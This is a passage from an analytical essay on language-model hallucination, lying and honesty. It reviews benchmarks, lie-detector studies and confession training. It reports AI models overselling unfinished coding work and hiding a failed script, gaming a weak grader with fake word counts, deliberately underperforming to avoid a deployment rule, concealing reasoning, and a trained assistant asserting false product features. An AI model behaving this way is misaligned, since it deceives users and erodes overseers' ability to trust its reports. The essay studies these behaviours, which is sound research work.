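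Google DeepMind's benchmark of easy questions is closer to this design. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people would find simple, in groups of four similar ones. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran each prompt several times on 18 models. The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each solved every group when one success in four was enough. When every answer in a group had to be right every time, they passed 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) identifies the leader as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

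Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. For the best models, inconsistent use is clearly closer to the truth. The drop over repeated tries is less surprising than it looks, though, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, will get four tries in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one of five leading models had failed, and chose ones where a failure would seem absurd, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

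Its results also have limited bearing on made-up facts. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs has misperceived the image rather than invented an answer to fill a gap. Requiring the model to be more confident before it answers would help only if it was less confident on the tries it got wrong, and that would have to be measured separately.

### What a leaderboard can't hold constant

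Released models differ in size, training data and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. Chatbots also run with hidden instructions and tools that AA-Omniscience leaves out, so a model's score may not match what its users see. Some entries may cover more than one model. For example, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5 with "Opus 4.8 Fallback", which suggests that an older model supplied some of the answers. A difference between two entries is therefore good evidence that something other than accuracy affects the number of errors, but it does little to identify the cause.

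Makers also have a reason to train for this test. Artificial Analysis includes it in its main Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10 points out of 100 and the non-abstention rate for 5, with more points for a lower rate. A model that declined every question would get 5 points, the same as one that answered every question and got half of them right. For a model with Fable 5.1's figures, replacing one wrong answer in every hundred questions with an abstention would add about 0.16 points. Replacing an abstention with a right answer would add almost nothing, because the same number of errors would be divided by fewer missed questions, which raises the rate. This is the reverse of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in most tests, and a maker who responds to it could lower the rate without making the model more careful elsewhere.

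Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.991. This shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole. But it made the comparison when it launched version 1.1, after removing the questions it had already published, so developers had probably had no chance to train on the new public ones. Repeating the comparison after a year could show whether models have memorised the public answers, but not whether they have learned to decline anything that resembles an AA-Omniscience question, since that would raise public and private scores alike.

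## Lies, bullshit, guesses or honest mistakes

Training can change how often a model guesses, but that doesn't make guessing a character trait. Training can also change how often a model uses bullet points, which people wouldn't call a matter of character. Whether hallucination is a character flaw depends on what a character trait involves besides being trainable.

In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), the philosopher Quassim Cassam defines an intellectual vice as a trait, attitude or style of thinking that regularly stops people from gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, and that deserves blame or at least criticism. Closed-mindedness and wishful thinking are examples. Philosophers usually expect a trait to last and to appear in different kinds of situation. Many also expect it to reflect what the person cares about, which is how they distinguish a liar from someone with a poor memory. Cassam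 doesn't think a vice requires bad motives, since a closed-minded detective may sincerely want to find the culprit.

### Do models meet the conditions?

A model's weights stay fixed after release, so in one sense its tendencies are stable, but its behaviour can change completely with the wording of the prompt. One added line made small open models decline most questions, and GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining when told to guess. We would hesitate to call a person honest or dishonest if a single sentence could switch them from one to the other. But students also guess more on exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers, and we don't conclude that they have no character. The tendency that matters is what a model does when nobody has told it how to handle doubt, and models differ in this. With no scoring rule in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 declined far more of the SimpleQA questions than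 GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4.

The evidence for consistency across situations is weaker. Claude 4.5 Haiku was cautious on two sets of short questions, but Nova Pro was cautious on one kind of question and much less so on another. The H-neuron experiments are the best evidence that a single tendency produces several kinds of bad answer, though impaired judgement could also explain much of the pattern.

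The hardest condition to show is a link to what the model cares about, partly because it's unclear what caring would mean for a language model. A workable substitute is to ask what influences its answers. A model would meet the condition about as well as any model could if it had usable information that a statement was probably false, but made the statement anyway because something else, such as pleasing the user, influenced its answers more.

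### Do hallucinating models fail a lie detector?

Lying means saying something you believe to be false. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, originally planned to call his post on shameless guesses "Lies, Not Hallucinations". His evidence was that features related to deception become active inside a model while it hallucinates. His source was probably *Representation Engineering* (2023) by Zou and colleagues, which he had cited for the same claim in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*.

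Zou and colleagues gave a model true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the direction in its internal activity that best separated the two conditions. This direction distinguished the two instructions in new examples with over 90% accuracy. They then combined the readings from the middle 20 layers into a dishonesty score for each piece of text. The score picked out deliberate falsehoods. They observed that it also picked out hallucinations, but left a comprehensive evaluation to later research.

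The detector also reacted when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and slightly when it truthfully reported a grade of D−. At that point the model gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign that the model might have lied, but uncertainty would also produce this split.

*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, a post that rebuilt the method for the small model Mistral 7B, tested what else sets the detector off. The detector reacted much more to made-up answers, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion", than to facts about Caesar salad. But it also reacted to short stories, correct computer code, correct answers to simple sums and the model's statements that it had no personal preferences. A program that printed "do as i say" ten times triggered it far more than one that printed "hello world".

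The experimenter suggests that the detector responds whenever the model does something other than recall a familiar fact, whether that is inventing a potion recipe or working out a sum. The "deception" signal is therefore some evidence that a hallucinating model isn't simply recalling a fact, but it doesn't show that the model is lying.

When a model is told to lie, it seems to use parts of its network differently than when it answers truthfully. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared as possible answers in its middle layers just before the reply began, and the researchers didn't find the same pattern when the model told the truth. Silencing 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers to roughly the rate of its ordinary mistakes, which suggests that those mistakes have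 another cause. But the researchers had chosen questions that the model rarely got wrong, so the rate had little room to fall further. A better test would be to silence the same heads on questions that the model usually answers by making things up.

Newer lie detectors have not settled whether fabrications are lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model under pressure contradicted the answer it had given when asked neutrally, then trained models to recognise such lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on instructed lies is therefore a poor guide to whether an invented court case is a lie.

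Researchers also struggle to agree on which statements are lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) says that earlier benchmarks often treat a lack of knowledge as deception, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label either way. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information, about a quarter changed. In some of their examples, the model picked the multiple-choice option marked with a star, then justified its choice without mentioning the star. They point out that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to what drove the choice, so what looks like concealment may not be. If it has no access, the model is more like Henry, the patient who said his children were adopted, than like a liar.

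### Guessing with nothing to lose

Alexander dropped the word "lies" because a model that invents a name usually has no better answer to hide. He still believes the model knows its guess is unlikely to be right. He calls hallucination an alignment failure, meaning that the model pursues the high score it learned to seek in training instead of the good advice the user wants.

His account of that training contains one error, the claim that wrong guesses go unpunished when a model learns to predict text. A base model in training spreads probability over the possible continuations instead of submitting a single guess, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real one. For an unknown birthday, an even spread over 365 dates gives a loss of about 5.9. Putting half the probability on one date and spreading the rest evenly gives an average loss of about 6.6. Training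 therefore does punish unjustified confidence, and the false birthday appears only when the program picks one date and writes it down.

The argument works better for post-training with a right-or-wrong reward, which led Wei and colleagues' Llama model to stop declining to answer altogether. Whether a model's internal signals mark a guess as poor varies from case to case. Gemma 2 2B had a clear internal signal that Norlandia wasn't a real country, but it still usually invented capitals for fictional countries, so "shameless guess" is a good description. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Karpathy's papers was closer to an honest mistake, because its internal signals wrongly marked the question as one it could answer.

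### Speech indifferent to truth

A bullshitter, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether a statement is true. This differs from being mistaken and from lying, since a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "bullshit" describes language models better than "hallucination", which suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is produced without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives. They are more confident that models produce the soft kind.

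The thesis that language models are indifferent to truth is plausible for a base model, which continues a text with falsehoods as readily as with truths if they fit. It is less plausible for an assistant that mainly declines to answer questions it would get wrong, as GPT-5-mini did, because what it says depends partly on whether it is likely to be right. Indifference seems to be a matter of degree, and researchers have tried to measure it.

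Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They take as its belief, *p*, the probability it gives to a statement being true when they put the matter as a multiple-choice question. Its claim is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's average belief in the statements it calls true and in those it calls false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it calls true. The index is near 1 if the model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Honest speakers and consistent liars both score near 0, because what they say depends on what they believe.

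They measured the index in small Llama models acting as shop assistants, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. Training raised the index by 0.285, and more than 80% of the trained model's replies earned the top satisfaction rating. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B said that the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
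|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row is closest to hallucination, because the assistant had no grounds for its claim. In the bottom row, it contradicted information it had. Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

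But the index can rise without any loss of concern for truth. Suppose the probabilities a model assigns to statements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it calls a statement true when its probability is above 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although every claim still depends on the model's belief. This rise is larger than the one in the experiment, and it comes entirely from the lower threshold.

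The shop results suggest a mixture of the two. If we apply signal detection theory to the top and bottom rows, sensitivity fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the criterion moved from almost neutral (0.02) to −1.24. The trained assistant's answers distinguished somewhat less well between products with and without the feature, and it was much more likely to say yes about either. An assistant completely indifferent to the truth would have had a sensitivity of zero.

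Alexander's shameless guesser also scores low on the index. A model that always picks the more likely option makes claims that closely follow its beliefs, even if it never admits doubt. A model could therefore have either fault, guessing or indifference to truth, without the other.

The shop experiment is still good evidence that a reward can teach a model to disregard information it has been given. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary assistants. In scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, human-feedback training increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and misleading half-truths by only about 8% to 10% each. People also found these hard to identify, with agreement among human judges of between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

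### Can a model without beliefs have a vice?

Bergstrom and Ogbunu, as summarised by Liang and colleagues, hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define its bullshit by the intentions of its designers. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for indifference inside the model, and a model can't be dishonest or careless.

Liang and colleagues reply that a model has an "effective" belief, which is its internal representation of reality, and an "effective" intent, which is the outcomes its behaviour prioritises. Without deciding whether these are beliefs and intentions in the full sense, researchers can estimate both, and we can predict that the trained shop assistant will promise features it has no information about.

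We need to settle whether a language model has intentions before we blame it. Cassam's definition of a vice includes blame or criticism, and nobody has shown that a model deserves either. The people who chose to reward customer satisfaction over accuracy are better candidates for blame. So the critics have a good case against calling hallucination a vice, but a weak one against calling it a disposition, because a thing can have a disposition without wanting anything, as fragile glass does.

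### Failing to try, or trying and failing

Alignment researchers distinguish what an AI is trying to do from how well it does it, without assigning blame. Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), calls an AI aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys you apples because it wrongly thinks you like them is aligned but mistaken. Similarly, a language model can lack knowledge, or misjudge what it knows, while trying to give a correct answer.

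A low answering threshold is harder to classify. A model may answer when it is unsure because training has shaped it to produce replies that look helpful, which would be a failure to try. Or it may try but be unable to apply a threshold, as seemed to be the case with the small open models.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means saying what one believes. A model that repeats a popular myth it has absorbed is honest but untruthful. An invented birthday is harder to classify. The date may be the model's best guess, but stating it flatly conveys confidence the model doesn't have. If the model has a usable estimate of its own doubt, leaving out that doubt is a kind of dishonesty about confidence.

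They also propose a standard that covers more than lies. A "negligent falsehood" is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system should have been able to recognise this. This standard suits hallucinations better than the concept of lying does, because it requires no evidence of intent to deceive. But it requires evidence about what the model could have recognised, so it again depends on the model's self-knowledge. The capital Gemma gave for Norlandia would probably count as negligent, but the invented Karpathy paper might not.

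### Overselling finished work

Much of the recent argument about models' character concerns how they report on their own work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, they often oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

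In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It added new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones, so the existing tests passed without checking any of the new code. It then said it had deliberately kept the old code to preserve compatibility. In another case, an AI ran a setup script that failed with error messages, but the AI reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked about it later, the AI knew that the script had failed.

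He calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from training on tasks that are hard to check, where a grader may reward work that only looks complete. He would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. But he doesn't think the models have coherent bad goals or are sabotaging his work, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies. He suspects the models have habits closer to motivated reasoning. For many of his examples, he isn't sure how much of the behavior is misalignment and how much is a lack of ability. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he chose tasks near the limit of what the models could do.

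Other researchers accept many of these observations but draw milder conclusions. The models generally admit their failures when someone asks directly, which we wouldn't expect if they were trying to hide them. Greenblatt, however, counts these admissions against the models, because they imply that the models may have known at some level that the work was unfinished. The comparison with a dishonest colleague is also questionable, because each new conversation with a model is in some ways more like a new trainee than a colleague who has already been warned. A manager who sees a hundred trainees each make the same mistake once has a training problem, and wouldn't call any of them pathological.

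Another reply is that innocent mistakes may be the greater danger. Users notice overselling even on fairly easy tasks, so developers have a reason to fix it and a way to tell whether they have. But a model that tries hard at a problem beyond its ability may produce a wrong solution that looks right to its users and to the model itself. The same applies to hallucination, since raising the confidence required before a model answers does nothing about falsehoods the model is nearly certain of. This reply doesn't dispute what Greenblatt saw, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that seems honest is reliable.

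Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

Overselling and inventing facts could have a common cause. A grader who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one will reward the convincing one. In the shop experiment, training on one reward increased both behaviours. The assistant made more claims when it had no information, and more claims that contradicted the information it had.

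There are also reasons to think that inventing facts and overselling work are different problems that only look alike. Base models invent facts before anyone has rewarded them for pleasing a grader, so at least part of the cause is different. If a single trait lay behind both, a model that oversells its work should also be unusually willing to guess at facts. Yet Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models that Greenblatt mainly complains about, was by far the most willing of four leading models to decline SimpleQA questions, even though he reports that he almost never saw models express doubt about the quality of their own work.

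The two also differ in what information the model has. A failed script leaves an error message in the conversation, which the model can report when asked. For an obscure birthday, the model has only a noisy internal estimate of whether its answer is right, and a follow-up question may produce another guess. Overselling is therefore the clearer example of a bad disposition, because the relevant facts are often already in the conversation.

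Researchers could test whether making up facts and overselling work share a cause by rewarding a model for declining factual questions it would get wrong, then checking whether it also becomes more likely to admit that its work is unfinished. If it oversells its work as much as before, the two habits probably have separate causes.

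## What each diagnosis implies for repair, testing and oversight

To repair a model, a developer needs to know which fault is causing its errors, but doesn't need to decide whether it has vices. Web search supplies missing facts but doesn't correct a habit of guessing. Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, but it makes the model more reliable only if the model can distinguish its guesses from its knowledge.

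### Matching repairs to faults

| Fault | Repair | Likely result if the model has a different fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Web search, more training data | A model with a low threshold still guesses whenever the search finds nothing |
| Unused knowledge | Rewording the question, reasoning first, asking again | A model that lacks the fact makes more guesses, and a few are right by luck |
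| Poor self-knowledge | Training on its own record of right and wrong answers, consistency checks | A model with a low threshold has a better estimate of its doubt and answers anyway |
| Low answering threshold | Rewards, scoring or instructions that favour declining | A model that can't tell what it knows withholds right answers about as often as wrong ones |

Kim and colleagues tested how much the success of a repair depends on the kind of error. They sorted two models' errors by re-asking the questions in different words, then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when some rewording of the question could produce the right answer, and 2% to 4% when none could.

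With instructions to give only the answer, re-asking produced the right answer for 62 of every 100 errors. A method with average results would flag 40 of those 62 errors and correct about 12. It would flag 24 of the 36 errors that re-asking never fixed, and correct one.

Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the errors that no rewording could fix, well above the other methods but low for a technique meant to supply missing facts. Search does far better for GPT-5 on short questions, so these methods probably often failed to find the fact the model needed. They also flagged every kind of error at similar rates, which means they spent effort looking up facts the model already had.

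Researchers often don't check whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would remove an error, though this is easy to test. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15% concluded that models need external knowledge. About three-quarters of those papers had not run this check.

Further training to add facts can damage facts the model learned earlier, as the experiments with invented place names showed. Search avoids that damage, but the model then has to detect when the retrieved document lacks the answer, which may be a separate skill. Across the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested, scores on invented entities, recent events and obscure facts were strongly correlated with one another (0.82 to 0.95). None of the three had a detectable correlation with scores on the redacted documents, although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. A company that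 picks a model because it doesn't invent books should still test whether it invents figures that are missing from a retrieved contract.

If a model can't tell which of its answers are right, abstention training pushes it to answer everything or decline everything. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and an error loses one point. A model that gets 40% of its answers right on some subject averages −0.2 points per answer, so training pushes it to decline every question. At 60% right, it averages +0.2, and the same reward pushes it to answer every question. Changing the penalty won't make it decline selectively. Most real models have some self-knowledge, and rewards for abstaining can improve it, so the outcome is usually less extreme. But a developer who sees a model swing between answering everything and declining everything should suspect poor self-knowledge before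 adjusting the penalty again.

Consistency checks can miss a different kind of error, one the model repeats when asked again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions and generated three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the mistake. The other made eight errors, and in two of them all three agreed. Agreement among the answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other. Asking the models for a confidence score predicted correctness much better, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94.

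These figures are rough because there were so few errors. The confidence scores also depended on wording. When the researchers rephrased the question about the same answers without changing its meaning, the scores for 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. A system that declines to answer below that cut-off would therefore change some of its decisions depending on how a prompt the user never sees is phrased.

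### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, or tendencies to act in certain ways under given conditions. A capability test should bring out the model's best performance, so researchers can allow several attempts, extra reasoning and permission to guess. To test a propensity, they have to run the model as users normally encounter it and count how often the behavior occurs.

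Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two diagnoses, because it counts a wrong answer the same as a declined one. In the SimpleQA results that OpenAI first published, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had almost the same accuracy, but o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors.

A capability test can also miss a large difference in behaviour. All 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested could read an answer from a document almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how often they made things up. A harder test of ability might explain some of that difference.

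To find out which fault is behind a model's errors, researchers can ask the same questions in three rounds:

1. Ask each question once, as a user would, with no scoring rule. Record right, wrong and declined answers separately.
2. Ask the questions it got wrong again in about ten different wordings that add no hints, and count a fact as known only if most of the answers are right. Ask the declined questions again with an instruction to guess.
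3. Ask every question again with a stated penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. Record which questions the model now declines.

Ten wordings are enough for most purposes, because Kim and colleagues found that ten gave nearly the same classification as thirty. Requiring a majority of right answers guards against lucky guesses.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in the first round, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. In the second round it gets 12 of those 40 right, so it probably lacks the other 28 facts or can't retrieve them. When told to guess on the 10 it declined, it gets 2 right. That 20% is well below its 56% success rate on the questions it chose to answer, so it has some self-knowledge.

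Suppose that in the third round, a three-point penalty for wrong answers makes the model decline 30 more questions. If it got 25 of those wrong the first time, its ordinary threshold for answering was too low and it can do better when asked. If it got only about 13 wrong, it is declining more or less at random and is poor at judging which of its answers are right. If instead the penalty doesn't make it decline any more questions, researchers can tell it the probability that each answer is right and see whether it then follows the rule.

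For 1,000 questions and 400 errors, the second and third rounds take about 4,000 queries each. That is a small expense for a company that trains language models, so cost is a weak reason to publish only accuracy.

### Users don't state penalties

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection to open rubrics, which is that real users seldom say how much harm an error would do. A model could learn to take account of a penalty stated in an exam question and still guess when someone asks about a drug dose. The right penalty also varies by question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

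This is a good reason to keep tests with no stated penalty, because they show what users will get. Open rubrics, which state the penalty, are still useful because they show whether the model can behave differently. If a model guesses by default but declines sensibly when it is told the penalty, the company running it may be able to fix the problem with a hidden instruction. A hospital, for example, knows that dosing errors are serious and can say so in that instruction, even if its patients never mention it. If the model does badly even with the penalty stated, it needs further training or an external check on its answers.

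A hidden instruction still sets one threshold for every question. A harder test is whether a model can work out the stakes for itself. Researchers could ask for the same fact in a pub quiz and in a safety calculation, then check whether the model declines more often in the safety calculation. Kalai and colleagues suggest scoring answers by context for this purpose, but admit that different harms are hard to quantify.

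### MASK, a test for lies

The rounds above detect guessing, but not a model saying something it has reason to think is false. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests for this by finding out what a model believes before judging its honesty.

It contains 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each has a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a later study that uses MASK, lists six kinds of pressure:

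- a situation that encourages the model to misreport a well-known fact
- private information in the instructions, with encouragement to tell the user something else
- a request to confirm a falsehood that the model has already told
- a request that invites false statistics
- a request to continue a draft that contains falsehoods
- a request to write disinformation

The researchers give the model the pressure prompt, then ask it about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the replies to these questions agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and the researchers compare the claim made under pressure with the belief. They count a contradiction as a lie, but not an evasive reply or any reply on a subject where the model has no consistent belief.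 They score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

Under pressure, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%. None of the main models was plainly honest on more than 46%, because many replies were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that negative correlation could come from the scoring. A model can lie only about something it has a belief about, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie about half of what they believe. If the small one has beliefs on 50% of the examples and the large one on 90%, their lie rates will be 25% and 45%. Scoring each model only on the examples where it has a belief is fairer, and Ren and colleagues do this in one of their analyses.

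Instructions and training can change how often models lie, as we would expect of a disposition. Telling two Llama 2 models to be honest raised the smaller model's honesty score by 12 points and the larger model's by 9. Training their internal activity towards an honest pattern raised the smaller model's score by 7 points and the larger model's by 13. Neither method came close to eliminating the lies.

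MASK is designed to detect lying, so its honesty score reveals little about hallucination. If a model invents a different birthday each time it is asked, it has no consistent belief, so the benchmark doesn't count the answer as a lie. If it always gives the same wrong date, the benchmark scores it as honest but inaccurate. A model could therefore hallucinate constantly and still get a perfect honesty score. To cover guessing, the test would need to treat "I don't know" as a belief and record how often a model that gives that answer under neutral questioning gives a definite one under pressure.

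### Overseeing honest mistakes and overselling

Honest mistakes should be most common on difficult questions. Overseers can focus their reviews on those questions and add redundancy, for example by having a second system answer them too. Redundancy works well only if the two systems fail on different questions. If a model made errors at random 9% of the time, three extra answers would all be wrong less than once in a thousand times. But Meyer and colleagues found unanimous support for four of nine errors, because the same model tends to repeat its misconceptions. A second opinion is more useful from a different model than from the same one, and an independent source is better still.

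A tendency to look successful concentrates errors where checking is weakest, because training removes the failures that graders notice. Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are easy to check and 100 are not. If it makes honest mistakes at a rate of 5% on both kinds, it makes 50 errors, and a reviewer who samples only the easy-to-check tasks will estimate the total correctly. Now suppose training has cut the error rate to 1% on the easy-to-check tasks and left it at 30% on the others. The model makes 39 errors, including 30 on tasks the reviewer doesn't sample, but the reviewer will expect only 10 in total.

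Reviewers of such a model should therefore concentrate on work that is hard to check, even when it is easy to do. A difficult equation may take a minute to verify, while an easy change to a program may take an afternoon if the only way to check it is to trace which functions actually run. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the model's own account, such as test output or the text of a cited source.

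Finding errors where checking is weak doesn't prove that a model guesses more when its answers are unlikely to be checked. People mostly ask about facts they don't know, so made-up facts will appear where users can't easily spot them even if the model is doing its best. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could take questions of equal difficulty, tell the model that someone will check its answers to some of them against a reference, and see whether it guesses less on those.

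### Will a model admit that it guessed?

Overseers could do much less checking if models reliably reported their own failures. Some evidence suggests they can. After GPT-4o replied, Ren and colleagues asked it a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure to lie. The model's answers to that question agreed with the benchmark's labels of honest or lying in 84% of cases.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report whether it followed its instructions. The model first answers as usual, then writes a confession in response to a system message. In the confession, it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. If the model cheats and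 then admits it, it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the chance that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The implication for overseers depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in half the tests, about 9% of its failures went unconfessed, but the share rises to 44% if it did so in only a tenth of them.

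Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they don't expect a model to learn to fool the confession grader too. On a hard programming task, an honest solution might pass the tests 10% of the time while a trick fools the task grader 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick it used, and the confession grader can easily confirm it, so admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

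An OpenAI experiment supports this. OpenAI asked a model for a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet the model admitted the failures more and more often, until it confessed nearly every time.

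This argument is much weaker for guesses. A grader can check a false word count against the text, but it can't confirm an admission of guessing by rereading the conversation, because an invented birthday looks the same whether the model guessed it or remembered it wrongly. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore likely to expose guesses that a model makes despite having doubts it could act on, and to miss those it makes because its self-knowledge is poor.

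That makes them useful for diagnosis, as long as researchers also ask for confessions after right answers. A model that always says it was guessing will flag every wrong answer, but also every right one, so its confessions will be worthless. *Did you lie?* (2026) found something like this in Llama 3.3 70B. The model confessed to inventing citations on 8 of 40 relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to do so, while two Qwen models confessed on one question each. Some of Llama's confessions may be true, since ordinary models do invent citations. But it also confessed to self-promotion on 7 of 40 questions, so it may just confess too readily.

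The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say that it was unsure. The trend reversed in one test, where the model deliberately underperformed to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers in that test but didn't say why. Monitors also looked for influences on the model's behaviour, such as hints. In many cases they did worse with confessions than with the model's written reasoning, perhaps because a hint isn't a wrongdoing to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the faults people ask about but leave out those nobody thought of.

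A comment on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts that the principle probably holds today but doubts that it will hold for much more capable systems. The training makes true admissions easy to reward, but when a model reports that its work is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the work, so false reassurance is no easier to catch.

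*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Training a model to admit one kind of fault may therefore lead it to admit others, even if the faults have separate causes. The paper's own method stores an honest reviewer in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reviewer can't change how the model normally behaves.

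Self-reports may soon matter more, because models' written reasoning may reveal less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than the previous model did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. OpenAI's confessions, in which a model reports on its own behavior, worked even when the model wrote no reasoning.

### Where developers file hallucination

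Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks, but they don't agree on where hallucination belongs in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, puts a section called "Honesty and hallucinations" in its alignment assessment. That section covers factual questions and the MASK benchmark, while the capabilities chapter covers tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports hallucination among the alignment results, next to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

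In 2023 the company still defined its honesty tests as checking whether models gave "accurate and factual information", as Ren and colleagues point out. A model can improve on such a test by learning more facts, without becoming more honest.

OpenAI said GPT-5 was more useful partly because it hallucinated less, followed instructions better and was less sycophantic. Its Astra card opens with seven safety points, none of them about hallucination. The alignment point is about whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised task.

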